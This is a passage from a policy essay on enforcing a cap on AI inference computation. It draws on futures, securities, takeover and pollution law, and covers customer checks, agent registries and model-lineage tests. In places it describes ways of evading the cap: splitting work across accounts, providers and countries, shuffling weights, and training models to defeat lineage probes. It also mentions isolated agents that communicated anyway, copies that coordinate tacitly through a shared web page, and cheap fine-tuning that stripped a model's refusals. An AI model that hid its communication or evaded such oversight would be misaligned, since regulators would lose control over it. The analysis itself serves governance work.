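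Another reason to slow such updates is that outsiders need time to test each new version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so an ordinary update invalidates them. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. That might keep the reports and approvals formally valid, but an inspector who compared files would find no difference even if the model's behaviour had changed. A regulator could instead let a service keep the exemption only if it left enough time between updates to shared weights for someone outside the company to test each one. For Composer, either outsiders would have to finish their tests within five hours or the company would have to release new versions less often.

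## Legal tests for common control and acting in concert

Two sessions can also belong together because one person directs both or because their owners have agreed to cooperate, even if a regulator never finds the channel between the owners' agents. Arbel and colleagues ask whether agents built on two companies' models could act "in sufficient concert to count as one agent". Courts and agencies have faced the same question about people and companies for decades, and a cap could draw on at least four of their tests.

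### Futures traders

American futures markets limit how many contracts one person may hold, partly to stop anyone from cornering a commodity. *Limits on Positions* (2017), a set of Commodity Futures Trading Commission rules, sets the limit for Chicago corn at 33,000 contracts across all months. A trader could evade this limit by opening more accounts, so the rules also specify which accounts to add together. This makes them the closest of the four tests to an inference cap.

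A person must add up the positions in all accounts whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, or in which they own 10% or more. People who trade under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as one person. CME Group's *Position Limits* describes the same control and ownership test for the limits at CME's exchanges.

An owner can avoid the 10% rule by showing that the two businesses trade separately. Neither may know the other's trading decisions or share the employees who make them, and each must use a separately developed trading system. Written procedures, including a requirement for separate premises, must keep their data apart. The current version of the exemption dates from December 2016 and sets no upper limit on ownership, so even a sole owner can qualify. A senior officer must certify in a notice to the CFTC that the business meets the conditions. The exemption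 takes effect when the CFTC receives the notice, but the CFTC can later ask for proof and withdraw the exemption.

Another exemption covers the independent account controller, a professional who trades for a client without day-to-day direction and doesn't know what the client's other controllers are doing. The controller's own total must still stay within the limit. None of these exemptions applies to a person who controls several accounts that follow substantially identical strategies.

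### Investors who act as a group

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of an American public company's voting shares must normally disclose the stake. Congress foresaw that several investors might cooperate while each stayed just below the threshold. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act therefore treats people as one person when they "act as a group" in acquiring, holding or disposing of shares.

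Investors are not legally presumed to belong to a group, so the evidence has to come from what they did. In a release in the Federal Register (2023), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists circumstances that courts have considered, including a common plan, strategy meetings, coordinated purchases and attempts to recruit others. It cites a 1978 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Savoy Industries*, for the principle that circumstantial evidence can be enough.

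The SEC proposed rewriting its rule on groups to make clear that investors can form one without an express agreement. Critics feared the change would make ordinary conversations between shareholders risky. The SEC dropped the amendment and instead issued guidance, which requires evidence of at least an informal arrangement or coordination towards a common purpose.

Under that guidance, investors can discuss a company, meet its managers together or submit a joint non-binding proposal without becoming a group. But if a large investor privately tells others that it will soon have to disclose its stake, intending them to buy shares, and they buy as a direct result, they may all have formed a group. This distinction between exchanging views and prompting action would be useful for agents that read one another's posts.

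### Concert parties in British takeovers

Britain's Takeover Code generally requires anyone who reaches 30% of a company's votes to offer to buy out the other shareholders. Investors acting in concert effectively count as one person, as Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Panel confirms changes to acting in concert definition* explains. The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) defines them as people who cooperate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to gain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid.

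Unlike the SEC, the Takeover Panel presumes that certain people act in concert unless they prove otherwise. These include a company and its directors, close relatives, and companies under the same control. In February 2023, the Panel replaced an older presumption, which used 20% ownership to identify associated companies, with tests based mainly on a 30% threshold. The tests apply at each link in a chain of ownership, so if one company has 30% of the votes in a second, which has 30% in a third, the Code presumes that all three act in concert, even though the first company's diluted interest in the third is only 9%.

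If a client gives an independent fund manager absolute discretion over trading and voting its shares, the Code attributes the shares to the manager instead of the client. The same normally applies if the client keeps some powers but never uses them.

This exemption can hide a concert party if nobody checks that the manager is independent. The Takeover Panel's *Executive Statement on MWB Group Holdings plc* (2024) describes three former managers who, with their associates, originally held about 29.7% of MWB's votes. In January 2010 they secretly raised their holding above 50% without making an offer. Two of the three men controlled about 15% of the company's shares, which other shareholders believed an independent firm managed. The case ended in July 2024 with an order to pay compensation of up to about £33 million plus interest.

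The Panel also looks behind formal ownership. CMS Law-Now's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) discusses David King's appeal over shares in Rangers Football Club. King had not personally bought the shares at issue and, according to those involved, had no apparent control over the entity that did. The article's main lesson is that the Panel looks through corporate structures when applying the Code, and that concert parties can form in many ways.

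### Neighbouring polluters

American air-pollution permits can impose extra duties on large sources, so a business has a reason to describe one large plant as two small ones. Regulators may treat operations as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on adjoining or adjacent land, and are under common control.

In a letter, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2018) applied the test for common control to a Pennsylvania landfill and Meadowbrook, a plant proposed next door that would turn the landfill's gas into fuel. Regulators had previously considered shared staff, equipment and management, and had sometimes found control because one business depended on another. The EPA narrowed "control" to the power to dictate decisions that affect whether pollution rules apply to a business or whether it complies with them. The ability to influence those decisions is no longer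 enough, and regulators should not presume control from dependence.

The landfill could burn all its gas if Meadowbrook closed, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers. Neither company could run the other's site. The EPA agreed that Pennsylvania could treat the two as separate. The agency also thought it unfair to make one company's officers certify operations they couldn't direct or inspect.

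This test already affects AI companies, but only for their air emissions. The EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* includes the Meadowbrook letter in its permit guidance. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* points out that combining a data centre with its on-site power plant can push their emissions over a threshold. The guidance on adjacency is based only on physical proximity. A data centre and its generators could therefore be one source of pollution even if the servers inside ran ten million separate AI systems.

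### Who is the owner, and who is independent?

These tests could be adapted to computation roughly as follows.

| Test | Owner or controller | Agreement | Match for an independent controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures limits | Whoever directs the agents, or owns a tenth of the business that does | An express or implied understanding between customers | A contractor who chooses its own agents' work and can't see the client's other projects |
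| Section 13(d) | Each customer | Coordinated work towards one result | No direct match, but agents that only exchange views stay separate |
| Takeover Code | A customer and the companies it controls | An informal understanding to cooperate | An outside contractor with full discretion |
| Air permits | Whoever can dictate what the agents compute | A contract that leaves one side no choice | A business that uses another's results but makes its own decisions |

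The owner in this sense is neither the company that owns the chips nor the one that trained the weights. Similarly, futures law lets a broker leave certain customer accounts out of its own total if somebody else directs the trading and makes each decision independently. An AI provider could leave out its customers' sessions on the same basis, but it would have to count the agents it directs for its own research.

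The idea of an independent controller is harder to apply to AI, because an agent can meet part of the description: it may work for days without further direction once a firm has given it a task. If that were enough, firms could gain an exemption by making their agents more autonomous. A cap should therefore require the controller to be an outside person or company. It should also keep the rule that controllers must not know one another's decisions, since agents on a team usually share their results.

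Two other phrases from the futures rules need changing. Two unrelated projects that use the same model could never show that they used "separately developed" systems. A rule about substantially identical strategies would also be far too broad if it treated projects that use the same weights as following the same strategy. A cap should instead depend on whether the projects have separate instructions, staff and results.

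### The four cases under two tests

The futures rules and the Takeover Code are the most promising models. Under Section 13(d), the regulator would have to prove that every group exists, without the help of presumptions. The air-permit test would treat a team's agents as separate if they ran in distant data centres. The futures rules fit best where one person directs the work, while the Takeover Code fits better where owners cooperate.

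The ten million unrelated chats would remain separate under both tests, because each user directs one chat and the provider is in the position of a broker. The Takeover Code would presume that close relatives act together, but a family's chats would still add up to a tiny fraction of the cap. A drafter should leave out the Code's presumption that some advisers act in concert with their clients. If it were applied to an AI provider, it might treat millions of customers as acting together because they all use the same company.

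Team would count as one system under both tests because one firm directs all ten thousand agents. Nobody would need to find an agreement between the agents or decide whether they had one objective. If the firm divided them among subsidiaries, the relevant facts under the futures rules would be control and ownership, and the Takeover Code's presumption that the companies were working together would apply.

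Mixed, the project that uses three companies' models, also counts as one system, so its owner would have to add up the three bills. A futures trader likewise can't get three limits by using three brokers, because the limit applies to the trader. The providers wouldn't be acting in concert merely by selling computation to the same customer, just as Meadowbrook's purchases didn't put it in control of the landfill.

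The answer under the two tests is less certain for Forum, where agents with different owners exchange messages in public. Suppose one agent offers to check the odd-numbered cases of a proof if somebody else will check the even ones, and another agent does so. An informal understanding is enough under either test, but the agents reached this one, and their owners may not know about it. If both owners had told their agents to find collaborators, a regulator could reasonably attribute the arrangement to them. An owner who had only told an agent to join a discussion would have a good defence. The SEC's two questions about a tip would help here. A regulator would ask whether the first agent posted the offer to prompt the work, and whether the second did the work as a direct result.

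A presumption would make such cases quicker to decide, since owners could produce the instructions they gave. Speed matters more for a cap than for a takeover, because an order issued fourteen years later wouldn't slow a project that lasts a month. The Takeover Panel also publicly censured a former MWB director for failing to consult it when in doubt. A regulator that answered such questions in advance could likewise require large customers to consult it when in doubt.

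### Copies that choose alike

All four tests look for control or some kind of cooperation. Copies of one model might instead act alike simply because they are copies.

Competition law bars competitors from agreeing on prices, but a petrol station may generally match the price across the road, even if both stations end up charging as much as a cartel would. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct cannot support a conspiracy claim without facts that suggest an agreement. Courts look for additional evidence, such as secret meetings or price rises that would make little sense for a company acting alone. European law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but these still involve some contact between the companies.

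This is partly because a court can order companies to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore a price on a large sign. Under the SEC's guidance in the Federal Register, similar actions by investors likewise do not conclusively show that they formed a group.

Copies of a model don't have to watch one another to coordinate. Suppose two players must each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random choices match 1% of the time, but players do better if some number stands out to both. Such a number is a focal point, an idea associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses focal points to compare more than 20 models with people on tasks that involve coordination, cooperation and competition. It studies heterogeneous models, so it bears more directly on Forum and Mixed than on identical copies.

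Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 test of repeated answers is closer to the case of identical copies, although it wasn't designed to study coordination. Even where the 1,000 answers first diverged, 992 used the same words, so two random runs would match there about 98.4% of the time. This is good evidence that copies given the same input can converge without contact, but it doesn't measure how well copies with different instructions would coordinate if they tried.

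Random sampling makes copies agree less often. If each copy chose 42 in the number game 60% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the remaining numbers, two copies would match about 36% of the time. Ten copies would all choose 42 only 0.6% of the time. But about 6,000 of 10,000 copies would choose it, which could matter a great deal if they were deciding whether to sell a share or obey an order.

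A cap on FLOP/s is still the wrong way to stop many chats from making the same harmful choice. Ten thousand chats running at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s each would together use only 0.2% of Aguirre's cap, so adding up their compute wouldn't prevent it. Adding up the compute of a fleet as large as Strangers would restrict the fleet, but mainly by denying people ordinary answers. Testing the model for dangerous shared tendencies, or limiting how many important decisions depend on it, would address the harm more directly.

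Making the same choices also does little to create the fast research team that Aguirre fears. If a thousand copies independently choose the same approach to a proof, they mostly repeat one another's work. They could divide it without talking if each had a number and knew to take the matching part of the problem, but some person or program would have to assign the numbers, and to collect the results before the group could build on them. Anyone enforcing a cap should look for that coordinator.

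The cap should count copies together once tacit coordination opens a channel between them. Copies might independently choose the same obscure web page as a place to leave results and look for others' work. A court might find no agreement, since they exchanged no messages to arrange this. But once one copy reads another's result, content has passed between their sessions, and a rule based on recent influence would count them together. Legal tests of agreement would therefore need a technical test alongside them.

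### Following instructions back to a person

A cap could group copies by the person or firm that instructs them, regardless of whether the copies communicate or how alike they are. Ten thousand copies working for one firm would count together, while copies working for different firms would count separately. This human link, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, is the best starting point.

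The OpenAI agents that communicated in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, so a regulator looking for an instruction to cooperate might have found none. But a common control test would still have counted them together, because OpenAI ran all of them.

The reply is less convincing when several parties give instructions to the same agent. A provider may use a system prompt to instruct the model to be polite and refuse certain requests in every chat, and a reseller may add its own rules before the user types anything. If every instruction counted as control, the provider would control all of Strangers. A cap could prevent this by applying the EPA's narrower definition to decisions about what to compute and how much. The user normally makes those decisions in a chat, but the provider makes them in a free service that researches its own questions overnight.

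Counting by instructions also fails when nobody told the agents to do what they are doing together. Forum's owners could each have asked for something harmless before their agents started building on one another's results. A single agent might also outlast the person who started it, or work for a company with no human shareholders, which Argentina's original plan would have allowed.

A notice rule could deal with some of these cases. If a regulator found that many owners' agents were working together, it could warn the owners and count together any agents still connected a day later. An owner's knowing decision to leave an agent in the group would be a fairer basis for an implied understanding than the agent's conduct alone. If nobody answered the warning, the provider could suspend the agent until somebody took responsibility for it.

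## Splitting work across accounts, providers and countries

A regulator can use tests of control and agreement to decide which customers to count together, but only after someone notices that the customers are connected. A firm that wanted to exceed an inference cap could divide its work among several accounts, providers or countries so that each part looked like a modest project. This is harder to prevent for inference than for training, mainly because cooperating agents exchange little data.

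### Why inference is cheaper to split than training

Suppose Team's ten thousand agents each send 1,000 tokens a minute. At about four bytes per token, the whole team sends 40 megabytes a minute, or 0.67 megabytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection could carry that traffic, so it hardly matters how far apart the chips are or who owns them.

Training usually requires sending much more data. Several copies of the model process different examples and combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes, or 5,000 times what the team sends in a minute. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that developers therefore prefer one large cluster with fast connections to chips scattered among data centres.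 The difference is shrinking, though, because some newer training methods need the copies to exchange data far less often.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds that a developer could need more than ten providers to keep a training run below a legal threshold at each. This would happen if the threshold were slightly above the computation used to train today's models and a clearly better model took ten times as much. Few companies have the capacity for a share that large, and the developer would have to avoid suspicion at every provider it used.

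This argument is much weaker for an inference cap, because far more companies can supply the roughly 1,000 H100s that reach Aguirre's reporting level than can host a frontier training run. The parts of a split inference workload also don't need fast connections between them.

### What splitting costs

One drawback of splitting work is repeated reading. Providers keep separate caches, so each one has to process the project's background text again. With a 100-billion-parameter model, reading a 10,000-token brief takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, which is about what Team computes in 20 microseconds. Moving an agent in the middle of its work takes much more computation, because the new provider would have to reread the agent's whole history. A team would lose a lot by constantly moving its agents, but little if they stayed where they were and exchanged only results.

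A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to travel halfway round the world and back through optical fibre. This delay is short for an agent that spends several seconds on each step, but it matters more when every step depends on another agent's previous step. Checking separate cases of a proof is therefore easier to split than editing one program together.

A group that needs many providers may also have to use weaker models for part of the work, since only a few companies make the strongest ones. But several companies may sell the same model. Ansari describes Anthropic's models as available through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. A cap would have to apply to a customer's total use of a model across all its sellers.

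An evader's biggest risk is probably the number of people involved. If three companies each had an independent 2% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one did so would be about 6%. With a hundred companies, it would be about 87%. The 2% figure is invented, and a company can report only what it suspects, but the example shows why rewarding informants could help. Egan and Heim suggest a reward for employees, modelled on American rewards for reporting money laundering.

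### Several accounts at one provider

A provider can look for patterns across all its accounts. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it traced networks totalling about 24,000 accounts to three AI developers, partly with other firms' help. Detection on that scale is encouraging, but the number of networks that providers have missed is unknown.

Providers also limit how fast an account can use a model. According to Ansari, Anthropic allows an organisation on its highest standard tier up to 10 million input tokens a minute. Processing input at that rate with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Together, about 30 such organisations would reach Aguirre's reporting level, and about 3,000 would reach the cap.

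A customer that wants more has to negotiate, which lets the provider ask who the customer is and what the work is for. Egan and Heim rely on a similar opportunity for training, because orders large enough for training usually go through a sales team.

### Several providers

When a project uses several providers, none of them sees the whole project. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes detecting a training run across one provider's data centres as relatively straightforward, but detecting one spread over several providers as much harder. Mixed poses the same problem for inference.

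A regulator can still limit how much a customer hides this way. If every provider reports customers above a set rate, the most that can escape all the reports is:

hidden rate = identities × providers × reporting level

A customer with one identity and accounts at 20 providers could hide at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a fifth of the cap. With five identities that nobody had connected, it could hide 10^20, the whole cap. Lowering the reporting level to 10^17 would cut both figures by a factor of ten, but it would also cover ordinary businesses, such as the data company in Guizhou, whose normal use comes to about 10^17 FLOP/s on a 100-billion-parameter model.

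Someone then has to combine the reports, but American competition law may restrict what rival providers can tell one another about their customers. Two federal agencies have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, which gives Egan and Heim some hope. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries on both their lists without revealing the rest. The method works only if both companies record the customer under the same identifier.

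Letting the regulator add up the reports would be simpler for large customers, and competitors would learn nothing about one another's business. Private matching would be more useful for smaller accounts that two providers separately suspected of working together.

### Several countries

Ansari points out that a single request may involve a user, a provider's headquarters, a data centre and a chip manufacturer in four different countries. If every country counted only the computation on its own territory, a project running at 10^20 FLOP/s across five countries could appear as 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in each and comply with the rules in all of them.

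A country could prevent this by counting the worldwide computation of any customer or provider under its jurisdiction. Several countries might then have jurisdiction over the same project, but this overlap is less of a problem than it is for taxes. If two countries applied the same cap to the same total, the project would face more paperwork but no tighter limit, whereas two taxes on the same income add up.

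Some of the necessary figures already exist. Ansari reports that Anthropic applies one shared quota whether a customer keeps its requests in the United States or lets the company process them anywhere. Location records are less reliable because they show the region a provider sent a request to, and nobody has measured which chip ran it.

Deciding which governments may see the totals is harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy. It suggests that providers report to the government of the customer's home country, which could exchange some of the information with its allies.

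Rivals would find such an exchange much harder to accept. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to help China's intelligence services when asked, and in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Governments that doubt the risks of AI might also attract business by staying out of the exchange.

*Governing Through the Cloud* considers denying advanced chips to countries that don't take part, though this could damage the American chip industry. Banking has the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and calls for extra checks on customers from countries that fall short. Ansari argues that inference monitoring would face the same kinds of evasion as banking, and would have no comparable response without a similar body.

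### Checking who the customer is

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, cloud companies would check large customers much as banks check theirs. A provider would record a company's registration, its directors, and the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. It would compare these details with government registries and report customers that met an official description of high risk. The proposal also covers AI agents that try to rent chips for themselves, since a provider would have to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity.

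Egan and Heim designed the scheme for training and explicitly exclude inference. They expect it to affect few customers because most use either far less computation than a frontier training run or at least that much. Inference probably has no such gap, since customers range from people with one chat open to companies that use a trillion tokens a day. Many would therefore fall just below any threshold for innocent reasons.

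Forgeries can also defeat identity checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that AI can already produce convincing images of identity documents and might do the same for business records. When an AI developer owns its data centres, no independent company can do the checks, so direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers would have to replace them.

Banking also gives some idea of the effort involved. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators didn't enforce cash-reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports and more evasion by customers. By 2022, financial institutions worldwide were spending an estimated $274 billion a year to comply with rules against financial crime. Checking every chatbot user would be a poor use of money, because almost none could come near the cap.

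In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suggests a different trigger for reports. Cloud companies would tell regulators when inference on a model exceeded its training computation by a set amount, unless the work was authorised or the customer trusted. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, Team would match that amount in about 28 hours, and a customer at Aguirre's reporting level in 116 days.

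This trigger would catch long projects better than short bursts. If the provider kept a separate total for each customer, opening a new account would restart the count, so the trigger would also need identity checks. Caputo acknowledges that it would be more intrusive than watching for training runs, because somebody would have to learn what the computation was for.

### Identifiers for agents

Two proposals from 2026 would identify the agents as well as the customers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Each agent would be registered with a third party, which would link it to a responsible person or company and issue a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little to a stranger, but the third party could trace it. The system would also record when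 someone copied an agent, split it into versions or merged it with another.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, likewise calls for standard agent identifiers and registries of models. It also calls for a way to report incidents before they grow into wider failures. Both proposals are meant to identify who is responsible for harm, and neither would add up anyone's computation.

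The same registry could serve that purpose for a cap. The identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each service sees a different one. This protects privacy by preventing two providers from matching their records on an agent, but it also prevents them from adding up its computation. The registry could add it up instead if providers reported each large user's rate under that user's identifier. It would pass on a name only if the total exceeded the legal limit.

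As with A-corps, the total would have to be counted for the owner behind the agents, or a firm could multiply its allowance by registering more agents. Registration would also have to be compulsory above some rate. Under the workshop's design, a business can deal with an agent without checking its identity. That may be enough for buying groceries, but a team trying to evade a cap would choose providers that didn't check.

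### Laws against deliberate splitting

American banking law divides responsibility between the bank and the customer in a way that would suit a cap. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. It doesn't have to find out what the person deposited elsewhere.

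The customer has a wider duty. The eCFR's *Structured transactions* forbids structuring transactions to evade these reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions* covers anyone who does this, alone or with others, with any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. A cap could similarly require each provider to add up what it knew about and hold the customer responsible for the rest.

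Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law about the largest online platforms, adds a useful second step. A platform company may not split up its services to get below the Act's size thresholds, and if it does so, the European Commission can still designate it as large enough to regulate. The two ideas could be combined in one clause:

> Nobody may split computation across accounts, companies or countries to stay below a limit. A regulator may count the split computation together, whatever the reason for splitting it.

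The second sentence matters because customers can have good reasons to use several providers. Some, like the owner of Mixed, want the best model for each task, and others want a backup in case one service fails. They shouldn't be fined for this, but their computation should still count.

A clause like this could also cover loopholes in the other rules, such as delaying results until just after a one-hour window closes, or spreading users over three nearly identical versions of a model. Its vagueness is a drawback for honest companies and another reason for the regulator to answer questions in advance. The clause would not help the regulator detect splitting. It would make evasion riskier for firms that the regulator can find and fine, but would have little effect on anyone else.

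### The privacy objection

All of this would let someone link a person's use of AI across companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access and usage patterns under unique user identities, as part of a system for controlling the training of frontier models. Similar records of chatbot use could reveal people's illnesses, legal troubles and politics. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unsettled whether privacy law would allow enough monitoring to enforce a rule.

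The best reply is that enforcing a cap requires linking only very large totals. With a 100-billion-parameter model, 10^18 FLOP/s is about 5 million tokens a second. Google's model APIs handled about 530 million tokens a second in October 2026, so at most 106 of its API customers could have exceeded that rate, and probably far fewer did. Nearly all would be companies. The reports would need to include each customer's name and rate, but no prompts.

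This reply doesn't cover customers who hide behind many small accounts, since finding them means looking at accounts below the reporting level. Providers already look at such accounts on their own services to prevent fraud. They could keep that work in-house and share only groups of accounts that they had good reason to think belonged to one large customer.

*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent customers would produce 50,000 false reports from a million small accounts, but only about five from the hundred largest. Hadfield and colleagues would have a neutral third party hold the records linking pseudonyms to names and disclose them only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. The rules for a cap could instead allow disclosure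 when a total exceeded the limit, and ban any other use of the records.

### Which evaders the available tools would stop

Ansari's survey gives a rough idea of how well existing tools would work against different evaders. The 15 of its 20 mechanisms that already have a commercial basis include token counts, account identification and rate limits. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative. These ratings describe whether companies already sell the underlying technology. A separate set of ratings considers whether each mechanism would hold up against a particular opponent:

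| Opponent | Adequate against low resources | Against medium resources | Against a state's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of someone else's service | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| A deployer, which runs the service itself | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The numbers are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked only seven of the readiness ratings, agreed with five and was slightly more cautious about the other two. Ansari also didn't rate the mechanisms for enforcing a limit on FLOP/s. But the pattern makes sense, because a user who splits work among accounts still depends on providers that have their own records and can cut off access, while a deployer can switch off the meter or falsify its readings.

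Ansari rates 17 mechanisms as inadequate against a deployer with a state's resources and three as partly effective: attestation by secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on agents' actions, and rate limits. Rate limits help only while the deployer needs someone else's platform. A government that runs a model in its own data centres has no outside provider to check its identity, slow it down or report its total.

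## Open-weight models run by many operators

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and run it without an outside provider, and a company can do so without a state's resources. A rule that counts AI systems by their weights stops working when many operators run the same model.

### Why the total breaks down

With a closed model, adding up every copy of the same weights groups unrelated users together, but the provider can at least act on the total. The provider has the logs, can require records from any cloud company that resells the model, and can turn customers away as the total approaches the cap.

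Once the weights are public, nobody has the logs for every copy. Suppose a hospital runs a downloaded model at 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one H100 can do, and everyone else's copies together use just under 10^20. A retailer on another continent then switches on a few more servers, and the total passes the cap. The hospital becomes part of an illegal system, although it has changed nothing and had no way of knowing the total. A law could protect earlier users and stop only the retailer, but that would require a worldwide register of operators. Holding the developer responsible wouldn't help, because it can't switch off other people's copies.

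### How many companies run them

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Their first finding is that these models are already widely used, but much of that use is "hard to track".

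The report's three case studies show why. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures can't be used to estimate how much they use the models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

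Airbnb's use is tiny compared with Aguirre's cap. If each of its 330,000 daily jobs took 10,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters (both generous guesses), the average would be 7.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 0.008% of the cap. But about 13,000 companies with the same usage would together reach the cap, and under a weights rule they would all break the law at once.

Download counts can't supply the missing total. The House report put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading repository at 41% over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44%, or 2.7 billion downloads, for popular new models. A Stanford count for the year to August 2025, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, gives 17%. These counts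 cover different periods and models. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of computation, because a whole company can run a model from one download, while an automated test may download the same file every day.

Hosting companies have better figures, but only for their own customers. Seven small providers linked to the cryptocurrency industry processed 226 billion tokens a day in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October*, 2026). At 100 billion active parameters, that is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in total, half of Aguirre's reporting level. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, recorded 137 trillion tokens in a week in early September. At the same model size, that would be 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. OpenRouter's total covers closed models as well as open ones, and the providers also count the same tokens in their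 own figures.

### When two sets of weights are the same

A weights rule also has to specify which files contain the same model. The simplest check is a file hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, which helps an inspector confirm that a server is running the model its operator declared. But changing the last digit of one weight in a hundred billion produces a different hash and, in practice, the same answers. Ordinary updates also change the hash, so Composer's five-hour updates could make it count as up to 144 different models in a month.

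The usual ways of altering a model cause different problems:

- *Fine-tuning* changes many weights slightly, and the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much the change matters. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how an estimated $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is far too little training to meet the EU's one-third test for a modified model.
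- *Adapters* leave the original file alone if the operator stores them separately, so its hash still matches. If the operator adds the adapter's numbers into the weights, the hash changes although the model behaves almost identically.
- *Compression* stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Every number in the file may change, but the model usually gives similar answers.
- *Merging* averages the weights of two or more models. The result has several parents, so a lineage rule would have to count its computation towards each family or divide it between them.
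- *Distillation* trains one model on another's replies. The new model may share no weights with its teacher, but it has learned much of the teacher's behaviour.

Distillation can place a model in two lineages. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on replies from its own R1 model. The resulting models belong with Qwen and Llama if they are grouped by weights, but with DeepSeek if they are grouped by their latest training. The House chairs also accuse leading Chinese developers of using distillation to copy abilities from American models. If the accusation is correct, a lineage rule that included distillation could add DoorDash's computation to the total of an American company whose model DoorDash never used.

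### Testing whether one model derives from another

Tests that compare the weights directly are the most reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the internal units in each layer of a model having no natural order. The test matches every unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If the models have a common origin, each unit tends to match the one in the same position, whereas the units of independently trained models match in random order. The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models, including a pair in which one model had received 750 billion tokens of further training.

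Someone can defeat that test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that lines up the units first. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, but it lacks the original's exact statistical guarantee. Both versions classify a distilled model as independent if its training started from fresh random weights.

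Weight tests are less reliable when models are more distantly related. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods recognised models with a shared base but often confused different sizes from one series with unrelated models. Their method, which compares the overall strength of the weights in each layer, separated the groups better. A legislature would still have to decide whether two sizes of Qwen count as one model.

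An inspector who can only send questions to a model has to identify it from its answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, pick 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. A model that gives the same wrong answers is probably related to the original. Over 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones.

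A 1% false positive rate is too high for searching a large repository. If a regulator tested a million models against one that had 1,000 real descendants, it would find about 878 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other models. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on the score alone. They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but an operator close to a cap could train its model to answer the test questions differently.

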